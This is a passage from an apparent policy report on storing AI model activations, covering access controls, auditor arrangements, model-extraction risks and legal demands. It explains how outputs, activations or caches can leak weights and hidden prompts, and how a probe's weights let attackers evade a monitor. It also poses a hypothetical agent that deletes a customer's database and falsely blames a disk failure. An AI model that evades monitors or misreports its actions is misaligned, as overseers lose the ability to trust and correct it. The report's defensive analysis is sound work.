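| Interpretability researchers | Building probes, explaining a model's behaviour | Raw vectors from invented or volunteered conversations; users' vectors only in a secure environment | Privacy team, for a written project | 90 days, renewable | Project number, program run, number of users, output released |
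| Engineers | Keeping the store running | File sizes, error rates, encrypted files | Standing; two people to decrypt anything | Four hours per repair | Repair ticket, keys used, bytes read |
| Customers | Checking alerts on their own accounts | Category, severity and time; no vectors | Their own administrator | As long as the alert record exists | Person, alert, any appeal |
| Outside evaluators | Testing the company's claims | Answers to fixed queries; vectors only in a secure environment | A manager outside the team under review | Length of the assessment | As for researchers, plus refused requests |

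Only researchers and evaluators get raw vectors. The score and text are usually enough for on-call staff to tell a break-in from a student's homework, and engineers who replace disks don't need readable records. The time limits are guesses, and a company should adjust them once it knows how long each job takes.

Fine-grained access controls are practical. METR (2026) reports that its own security system uses a proxy to check authorisation on every request to a company's unreleased model, and that its researchers can open transcripts only from models they have clearance for. Software escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours, and periodic reviews catch permissions that should have ended. METR is a nonprofit much smaller than the companies whose models it tests, so such controls should not be too difficult for those companies.

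A useful entry in the query record lists the individual who ran the query, their device, the project or alert number, the exact query, the probe it used, how many users' records it read, and how many bytes left the system. The entry should refer to the result without including it, because a score copied into the log would be as sensitive as the original in the store.

Users may have a right to see part of the access log. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that people can ask when and why an organisation consulted their data, though usually not which employees did so. A provider that doesn't log the purpose of each access couldn't tell them why.

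### Fixed queries, secure environments and exports

With fixed queries, outside researchers choose the questions and the company runs the queries. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed studies of real conversations, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed only aggregate results. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, each group's study covered about 250,000 conversations from consumer plans and excluded business customers. The researchers had about 60 days, never saw a transcript or a user identifier, and received 2,077 rows of data in total.

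The pilot covered conversations, but the same arrangement would work for activations. An evaluator could ask how often the cyber probe fired on harmless coding sessions in March, or whether a new model recognises tests more often than the old one. Evaluators can use fixed queries to test a hypothesis stated in advance, but not to train a new probe, read the passage that set off an alarm, or notice something nobody thought to ask about.

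Even aggregates can expose one person. Suppose an evaluator asks for the average activation of $n$ users, $\bar h_n$, and then for the average without one of them, $\bar h_{n-1}$. Simple subtraction gives the missing user's activation:

$$h=n\,\bar h_n-(n-1)\,\bar h_{n-1}$$

A minimum group size doesn't stop an evaluator from isolating one user's data by comparing two groups that differ only by that user, because both groups may have thousands of members. Comparing counts reveals only whether the probe fired for that user, but comparing precise averages reveals all 8,192 numbers in the user's activation data. The company can add random noise to each answer, but an evaluator who asks the same question 10,000 times can average the answers and reduce the noise's standard deviation from 14 to 0.14. The system should therefore save each noisy answer, return it whenever anyone repeats the question,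 and refuse questions about groups that differ by only a few users.

Analysis inside a secure environment allows much more. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like through a remote interface but can't copy the model's parameters. They think this barely limits auditors, who can still study internal mechanisms, fine-tune the model, and search for weaknesses using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. A supervised room on the company's premises offers more flexibility, but auditors have to travel there. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear facilities on site, with over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

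Casper and colleagues also discuss giving auditors a mock model and mock data, so the auditors can develop tests for the company to run on the real model and data. This would suit an activation store well, because researchers could write and debug their programs on activations from invented conversations, and only finished code would run on users' records. Inside the environment, they could train new probes, look for unexpected features, or replay a conversation with one word changed. They couldn't combine the records with outside data or repeat the analysis after their access ends.

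Checking what leaves the environment is difficult. A linear probe for one layer of the example model consists of 8,192 weights and a constant, and an activation from that layer is also 8,192 numbers. Somebody could therefore take out a user's activation in a file labelled as a probe, and the file size would look right. Releasing only scores and statistics is safer. If another team needs the probe, company staff can retrain it from the researcher's logged code.

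Exporting raw data permits every other kind of analysis, including comparisons between companies, methods that the company would rather not run, and an independent check years later. It is also irreversible, because the company cannot verify that a recipient has deleted the data. One layer of activations for a million tokens takes 16 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Companies should almost never export users' raw activations. Exporting activations from invented prompts avoids the privacy problem but still exposes the model, unless its weights are already public. If they are, the company can send only the text, because anyone can run it through the model to reproduce the activations.

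### What the store reveals about the model

Providers keep the weights and design of their strongest models secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly because a copy might lack safeguards. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by Carlini and colleagues (2024) was an early demonstration of how much an ordinary interface could leak.

In its last step, a model multiplies the final activation $h$ by a large matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If an attacker collects these scores for many prompts and puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$, then

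$$Z=WH$$

where the columns of $H$ are the activations that the attacker can't see. Each activation has only $d$ numbers, so after $d$ different prompts every further column of $Z$ is a mixture of earlier ones. The point at which this happens reveals $d$, the model's width. The attacker can also recover $W$, except that an unknown $d\times d$ matrix remains mixed into it.

The interfaces of the time returned only the few most probable tokens, but customers could raise or lower the odds of chosen tokens. The researchers did this repeatedly to reconstruct the full list of scores. For under $20, they extracted this last matrix from OpenAI's small models ada and babbage. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. The attack recovered none of the layers beneath the matrix, so it did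 not yield enough to run a copy of the model.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir and colleagues reconstructed hidden prompts from the probabilities a model gave to possible next tokens over several steps of its answer. In one test, their method raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%. Storing activations from a developer's hidden instructions carries the same risk of revealing those instructions.

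Raw activations reveal more about a model than an interface that returns only output scores. The model's width, $d$, is the length of each final activation vector. Someone who has both the final activations $H$ and the scores $Z$ for $d$ prompts with linearly independent activations can compute the output weights exactly, as $W=ZH^{-1}$. Casper and colleagues warn of the same risk deeper in the model, where an auditor who receives the products of weights and activations may be able to reconstruct the parameters.

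An activation store that includes the key-value cache could reveal some of the model's weights. A layer computes the values in its cache by multiplying the incoming activation, after a standard rescaling, by a weight matrix $W_V$. In the example model, the activations and cached values for about 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) would in principle be enough to solve for that layer's $W_V$, though a thief would want more because of rounding. A sensible rule is therefore never to release a layer's activations and its cache to the same outsider, although it is based on the algebra and not on any published attack.

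A developer can copy a model's abilities without its weights by distillation, which means training a new model on the stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that do this through networks of fraudulent accounts, and gives early evidence that new defences have cut the data these campaigns harvest by 90 to 99%. Those defences protect the model's ordinary outputs, so an exported activation store would bypass them. A copy might also learn more per token from the store, because researchers have long trained small models to match a larger model's activations as well as its answers. How much this would help with a current frontier model is unclear.

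The probes need protection too. An attacker who has a probe's weights and threshold, and can compute the activations, can reword a request in private until it scores below that threshold. Providers should therefore guard the weights of a working probe more closely than the scores it produces.

### Whether auditors need internal access

In January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models could mostly only send prompts and read the answers, which is called black-box access. Casper and colleagues, writing that month, object mainly that no finite set of prompts can cover all possible inputs, so these tests can reveal faults but can't rule them out. They add that a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying faults.

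Internal access can help an auditor test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users and look for pandering. With internal access, the auditor can also check whether any classifier can use the model's activations to tell the two groups apart. If none can, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. That would be stronger evidence than many innocuous answers, although a weak classifier might miss information that is there.

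Such a classifier would produce a list of people's political opinions if it were run on stored real conversations. The auditor can instead test with invented conversations featuring conservative and liberal characters, which work as well or better because the auditor knows the right answer for each.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because it arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. These are good reasons to admit evaluators early and show them internal records, but they have little bearing on whether evaluators should have access to users' activations. The strongest reason to use those activations is to find out whether a model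 behaves differently in tests than in real use, and evaluators could learn much of that from a fixed query that returns only rates.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit. Black-box tests show how a system behaves, can be used on any design, and carry fewer of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when auditors need deeper access, so it conflicts less with Casper and colleagues than the titles suggest.

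Every additional reader is another person whom a thief could bribe or hack. Casper and colleagues reply that confidentiality contracts and on-site work can reduce this risk to the level employees already pose. Employees may even be the greater danger, since rival developers regularly try to hire them. Their argument is persuasive for six people on company laptops, but it doesn't justify a remote interface for dozens of institutions. Casper and colleagues concede that designing one that is both secure and flexible enough is an open problem.

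### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

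OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the scope of each organisation's assessment in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research and Transluce add their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

| Evaluator | Scope | Material | Publication |
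|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools comparable to those of risk teams | No veto; redactions in listed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six people, four months | Models, checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a test of monitoring is planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask for delays |
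| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, past transcripts | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Goodfire's work requires activations, but from training runs, not customers' sessions. Transluce's terms mention neither activations nor user data. OpenAI's lists for Apollo Research and METR don't mention activations either, though anyone allowed to run a checkpoint with the right tools can produce them from test prompts. At Anthropic, what METR can access depends on what the company's own risk teams can access. Anthropic may redact customer data, among other things, which suggests that the evaluators could come across some. Contracts like these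 should state explicitly whether evaluators may read users' conversations, activations, both or neither.

The redaction terms matter particularly for work on internals. Сизов reports that Anthropic's listed categories include information about model architecture. A finding such as "the signal appears at layer 30 of 80" is hard to publish without revealing some of that information. The terms can also be broader than that list. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and could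 not discuss.

That was a sharp change from earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted any company redactions that were important to its conclusions. In a March review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) counted five redactions, checked the reason given for each and disputed some of the labels. It agreed that disclosure would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more. Recording redactions and checking the reasons for them takes little effort, and any agreement that allows redactions should require it.

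Some of OpenAI's terms are worth copying, and others should be avoided. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's findings unredacted. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wants time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but the agreement should specify how long the delay lasts. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, since the July intrusion came largely from such a model.

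Sam Altman had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider OpenAI's programme far short of that. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

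Independence is a problem at Anthropic as well. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the METR arrangement began, answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it assesses, and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed the ties itself. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also receives model access and free usage from the companies. Gyges is right about revocation, and no voluntary agreement can fully fix that problem. Still, METR opened its November report by stating how much Anthropic had cut, which an evaluator with no independence would be unlikely to do.

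A company could discourage itself from revoking access by agreeing in advance to publish its reasons if it ends an assessment early. It should also let evaluators keep their methods and test prompts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second evaluator can repeat a test on invented prompts without seeing the first evaluator's data.

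### How access rules fail

A few contractors at data-labelling firms that worked for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, the password that lets software use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

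An activation store has to rely on its query record instead of that tip. Shared credentials show up there as one login active on two devices at once or for 20 hours a day. AI agents make this pattern less reliable, because a researcher's agent may legitimately run thousands of queries overnight on several machines. Each agent therefore needs its own identity in the record, along with its model version and the person responsible for it. It would also be wise to keep a monitored model from seeing its own probe scores, since it could learn from them which behaviour goes unnoticed.

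Purpose drift, where someone uses approved access for an unapproved purpose, is harder to notice and often involves no bad intent. For example, a researcher might get 90 days of access to study why the cyber probe misfires on coding sessions, then try a distress probe in the sixth week because the same conversations are already loaded. If the approval lists the permitted probes and each log entry records the probe used, software can flag the mismatch the same day. It can also check for queries about a single user. Studying false alarms involves analyzing thousands of accounts together, so ten queries about one account suggest an interest in that person.

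A bulk export limit based on the size of the whole store would never catch somebody who copies only each day's new records. The example provider's store of flagged exchanges grows by 8 GB a day, which software reading 2 GB a second can copy in four seconds. The amount of data released is a better signal than the amount read, because training a linear probe may mean reading gigabytes but the result takes only 16 KB. An alert at one megabyte would catch anyone removing more than about 60 raw activations at once. But a megabyte can also hold 250,000 token IDs, so a person who reconstructs the text inside the environment could take out whole conversations without triggering the alert. The provider should therefore use the log to total each person's releases over months, and somebody should read a sample of them.

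That reviewer shouldn't be a user of the store, and shouldn't rely on random checks alone. If 1% of queries are improper and the reviewer examines 20 a month, the chance of finding one in a given month is about 18%. Planted records work better, and the invented conversations that testers already use to check deletion can serve this purpose. They belong to people who don't exist, so nobody has a reason to look them up, and anyone who does should have to explain why.

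## Answering regulators and courts

A provider must comply with a valid order from a regulator or court, though it can refuse a request from an outside evaluator. No regulator or court is yet known to have demanded stored activations. The closest precedent is a copyright case in New York, in which a judge stopped OpenAI from deleting ChatGPT conversations and later made it hand over 20 million of them.

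### Who can compel disclosure

| Authority | Legal basis | What it could reach | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Information about general-purpose models; live access to their internals | Usable since August 2, 2026 |
| Market surveillance authorities | AI Act, Articles 21 and 74 | Documentation, data sets and logs of high-risk systems | Depends on the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 |
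| Data protection authorities | GDPR, Article 58 | All personal data in the store | In force |
| California | SB 53 | Incident reports | In force |
| New York | RAISE Act | Incident reports | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Courts | Rules of procedure and evidence | Whatever is relevant and proportionate | In force |

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. Incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

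The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, lists the kinds of access that such an evaluation may involve, including access to the weights, to the hosting infrastructure, and "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The last of these nearly describes activations, though it doesn't name them. It would let the Commission's experts run their own prompts and read the resulting activations, but it doesn't obviously cover recordings of users' past conversations. To get those, the Commission would more naturally rely on Article 91 and would have to show that it needs them. It could also argue for a wider reading, because the regulation allows access at every level that the provider's employees have, and some employees may be able to query stored activations.

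The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's tests. A provider that stores activations therefore needs a way to exclude chosen sessions, and should build it before the first request arrives.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, will supervise most high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. Article 74 gives them access to documentation and to training and testing data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Article 21 gives authorities access to the logs that Article 12 requires systems to record automatically, so a provider that stores activations in the same file will find it harder to withhold them.

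Article 78 requires all these authorities to protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it once they no longer need it. A provider can cite the necessity rule when it offers scores instead of activations.

Data protection authorities have the broadest powers. They can demand any personal data they need for their work, enter premises and inspect equipment. They can also order a provider to erase its stored activation data, perhaps while a court is ordering it to preserve the same records. A provider in that position should tell both about the conflict and ask one of them to change its order.

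The two American state laws mostly require reports. Under SB 53, developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Scores from a deception probe might be the first sign of such an incident. It is untested whether a company has "discovered" an incident if it has stored the scores but nobody has read them.

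New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline. Lawmakers rewrote much of it after the governor signed it in December 2025, so older summaries are unreliable. Neither law requires developers to hand over activations, but a state attorney general investigating a violation could try to get them with an ordinary subpoena.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. They allege that OpenAI trained its models on their work without permission and that ChatGPT repeats some of it to users. Any evidence of that repetition would be in users' conversations, some of which OpenAI routinely deleted, including temporary chats and chats that users had erased.

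On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to start keeping every output log it would normally erase, and to store those logs separately. The order affected a huge number of people with no connection to the case, so someone who had deleted a conversation about an illness could no longer count on OpenAI to erase it. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in force in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025).

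OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. According to TechRound, OpenAI could then return to its usual deletion schedule, but the publishers could still examine the data already saved and certain flagged accounts.

By then the dispute was about which conversations the publishers would see. They had first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and finally agreed to 20 million. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In October 2025 it became clear that the publishers expected the whole sample under the agreement, while OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and in December refused to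 reconsider.

In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that a conversation can remain private after software has removed the names. The company hadn't designed its de-identification process to remove medical details, trading strategies or confidential source code. It cited AOL's 2006 release of search queries from 650,000 unnamed users, which two Times reporters used to identify one of them. The ChatGPT users weren't parties to the case and had no opportunity to object. The publishers themselves estimated that only 0.001 to 0.006% of the conversations, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million, were specifically relevant.

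OpenAI proposed to find the relevant conversations with keyword searches and text matching, and to describe the rest with classifiers. It pointed out that Wang had told the parties to use classifiers and other non-content information for its API logs. It also complained of a double standard, because the Times had so far successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chat logs.

Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere, but she found that even conversations without any of the publishers' text were relevant, because OpenAI's fair-use defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT. Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) lists the three safeguards he considered adequate: reducing the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, de-identifying them, and limiting who may see them through a protective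 order. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein distinguished it because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI (quoted by the law firm Pearl Cohen). He also rejected the argument that the court had to choose the least burdensome alternative.

OpenAI says it complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant to the case.

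In their July 9, 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that it kept deleting conversations after the preservation order and therefore had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The first version of the sample, delivered in December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions by an AI tool. Wang called it "unusable", and in January OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions.

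The motion's most serious allegation concerns OpenAI's statement to the court that it couldn't readily search its conversation logs, which was a main reason for using a sample. The publishers say a company witness later revealed a separate collection of 78 million conversations, already de-identified, and tools for searching such data. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce that collection and another of 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that she left the privacy arrangements for the parties to discuss at a settlement conference.

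The publishers now want Wang and Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduces their work. OpenAI disputes their allegations. It answered on August 14 that the motion mischaracterises events and attacks routine practices in a heavily litigated case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). No ruling is known as of December 5, 2026.

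### How the rulings would apply to activations

These orders concerned text, so any application to activations is an argument by analogy.

Activations would have added little to the copyright case, because the text already shows whether ChatGPT repeated an article. A publisher might argue that they show whether the model was reciting or composing, but a court would probably first ask why the text wasn't enough. Relevance is much easier to show when a case depends on what the company knew. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI denies responsibility. Stored probe scores could serve as the same kind of evidence. A claimant would only need to show that a probe had flagged a danger and nobody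 responded, without any theory about the model's inner workings.

A provider asked for activations would have a stronger argument about burden than OpenAI had. If the 20 million conversations averaged 2,000 tokens (an assumption), their token IDs would take 160 GB, while one layer of activations from the example model would take 655 TB. If the May 2025 order had covered one layer of all the example provider's traffic, the provider would have had to keep about 2,200 TB by September 26, compared with 0.5 TB for text. A provider that stores activations only for flagged exchanges would have little basis for arguing burden.

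De-identification, one of Stein's three safeguards, works badly for activations. Software can black out a surname in a transcript, but deleting the surname's activations doesn't remove all the information about it, because attention has already carried some into the activations for later tokens. A provider could redact the text and run it through the model again, but the new activations would record the model's response to a different prompt and would no longer be evidence of what happened. That leaves the other two safeguards, a small sample and strict limits on access. The provider should also ban inversion and access to the weights outside a secure environment.

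Stein's remark about voluntary disclosure also fits activations less well, because a user chooses to type a message but doesn't choose to disclose the model's guess about their religion or health. A judge could still reason that anyone who talks to an AI model accepts that it will process what they say.

### Whether deleting activations avoids exposure

A subpoena cannot recover records that no longer exist, and a company may delete records routinely until it has reason to expect a lawsuit or an investigation. After that, US federal courts can penalise it under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure for losing electronic evidence it should have kept, but only if it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and the evidence cannot be restored or replaced. Replay is therefore useful legal protection, because a provider that deletes activations but keeps the exact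 tokens and a runnable model can argue that the lost data can be replaced.

For the same reason, a provider that deletes activations may still have to reveal them. US rules let a party inspect, test or sample an opponent's electronic records, so a claimant could ask for a supervised replay. The provider would object that it doesn't have to create new evidence for the other side, and it is unclear how a court would rule.

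A court might even order a provider to start recording activations. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California held that data passing through a server's working memory counted as electronically stored information. It ordered the file-search site TorrentSpy to start keeping some of that data, though it did not punish the site for not keeping it earlier. Activations in chip memory are similar but far larger, which gives a provider a good argument for limiting such an order to particular accounts.

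Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply with an order to disclose evidence. The directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, with protection for trade secrets.

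Storing less data reduces what a provider has to hand over, but also the evidence it can use to defend itself. The records most likely to embarrass it are alerts it ignored, and it can't run a safety programme without those alerts.

### What a probe score can prove

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's database and then reports that the disk failed. A deception probe scores the report at 0.93. The customer's lawyer wants to tell the court that the model knew it was lying.

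The score shows that the activations resembled those from examples somebody had labelled deceptive. That is some evidence that the model represented its report as false, but the model might also have been representing the topic of deception, perhaps because its instructions included a warning against misleading customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to treat activation probing as a forensic indicator, not automatic proof of a cause, because these methods are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard to reproduce independently.

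Lawyers can also find a high score by looking long enough. If a probe gives a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless passages, and a session has 2,000 independent passages, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{2000}\approx 86\%$$

An expert should choose the probe, the threshold and the passages before looking at the results, and disclose every probe tried. The expert also needs an error rate measured on material similar to those passages, because a rate from coding sessions is a poor guide to how the probe performs on conversations with distressed teenagers.

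Experiments give better evidence about causes. If the probe has weights $w$, an expert with access to the model can remove the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u,\qquad u=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The expert then runs the model many times from the moment before the false report, with both the original and the edited activations. If the agent blames the disk in 60 of 100 ordinary runs but only 5 of 100 edited runs, whatever the probe detects probably contributed to the false report. The expert can remove a comparable random direction to check whether the edit simply damaged the model. If removing the probe's direction changes nothing, the result is less informative, because the model may be able to produce the same answer in another way. Even a clear result explains only the model's behaviour. The court must decide whether that amounts to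 knowledge or intent in the legal sense, and most claims against a company depend on what its people knew and did.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider with full internal access can support stronger conclusions than a regulator who sees only outputs. If a provider's expert relies on activations, the opposing expert should be able to run the same analysis, and others, in a secure environment. Otherwise the provider could run twenty probes and present only the one with a favourable result.

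### Proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side presenting an expert to show that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and uses reliable methods that were reliably applied. An interpretability researcher who explains a probe score would have to meet that standard. It is less clear whether the rule applies if a company submits the score alone, or through an employee who only ran the software.

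The proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. The judges' advisory committee on evidence published a first version in August 2025, covering "machine-generated" evidence, a term that most commenters considered too broad. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the committee has since redrafted the rule to cover the products of artificial intelligence. The side offering such evidence would have to meet the Rule 702 requirements, ordinarily by having an expert explain how the system reliably produced the result. A judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

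The redraft would very likely cover a probe score offered to prove that a model was deceptive, because the score is a machine's prediction that would otherwise need an expert witness. It would also cover a verbaliser's description. It probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot's answer offered only to show what the chatbot told a user. Raw activations are harder to classify, but explaining them to a jury would require an expert anyway.

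The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule for now. In June the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* mentions a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Until then, a party that wants to use activations in a federal court should bring an expert who can satisfy Rule 702.

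### Lessons from cockpit voice recorders

Aviation faced a similar conflict between learning from recordings and using them against people. Cockpit voice recorders help investigators understand crashes, but they also capture pilots' private conversations, sometimes in the last minutes of their lives.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, defines the purpose of an investigation as preventing accidents, not assigning blame. It bars states from releasing cockpit recordings for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may not publish the recording, but it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. A party to a lawsuit can get more than that only if a judge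 listens in private and finds that a fair trial requires it. The judge must then restrict how the parties use the material. US law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports in claims for damages.

A similar rule for activations might lead companies to store more evidence, since they wouldn't expect claimants to search it for damaging scores. It would also give users some protection against strangers reading inferences about them. But AI differs from aviation in ways that weaken the comparison. The rules protect pilots partly so that they will speak freely, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't affect a model's output. AI companies, unlike airlines, may choose to record nothing. They also usually hold the records and investigate themselves, whereas the NTSB is independent of the airline.

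That last difference makes the liability objection serious. Suppose a company's activations show that its chatbot represented a user as a child throughout a harmful conversation. Under a broad protected-use rule, the company could study this privately, fix the model and keep the finding from the child's family. The problem is smaller in aviation because claimants still have the wreckage, radar tracks, maintenance records and usually the data from the flight recorder. An American law on medical safety similarly protects hospitals' confidential safety analyses but not the patient's original records.

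A narrower rule could work, but it would need legislation because a company can't create a legal privilege by contract. The proposed rule would protect only raw activations and an independent public investigator's analyses of them. It would never cover the conversation, the commands an agent ran, or any alert that staff received or should have received. A judge could inspect protected material in private and release what a fair trial requires. A company that used any protected material in its own defence would lose protection for the rest. Only companies that record to a set standard and give the investigator access would qualify.

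There is no evidence yet that fear of lawsuits stops companies from storing activations. Cost, privacy law and the availability of replay explain well enough why they don't. Without an independent investigator comparable to the NTSB, a protected-use rule would mostly benefit defendants, and ordinary protective orders are the better tool for now.

### Handling a demand

The procedure below is a proposal. A provider should assign each step to a named person in advance, because the shortest deletion periods leave only hours to act.

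1. Verify the sender through contact details found independently. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who posed as police with forged emergency requests. Then check which law the demand relies on and whether it covers these records. An American order for European users' data needs particular care, because under Article 48 of the GDPR a foreign order isn't by itself enough to justify a transfer. If a customer holds the data under a zero-retention contract, refer the sender to the customer.
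2. Freeze the records that the demand describes on the same day, before arguing about its scope. This includes activations close to deletion and the model version needed for replay. Leave everyone else's records on their normal schedule.
3. Find every copy before telling a court or regulator what exists. Research collections, analytics systems and compressed archives all count. Whatever Wang and Stein decide about sanctions, OpenAI's dispute shows how damaging an inaccurate description of a company's own data can become.
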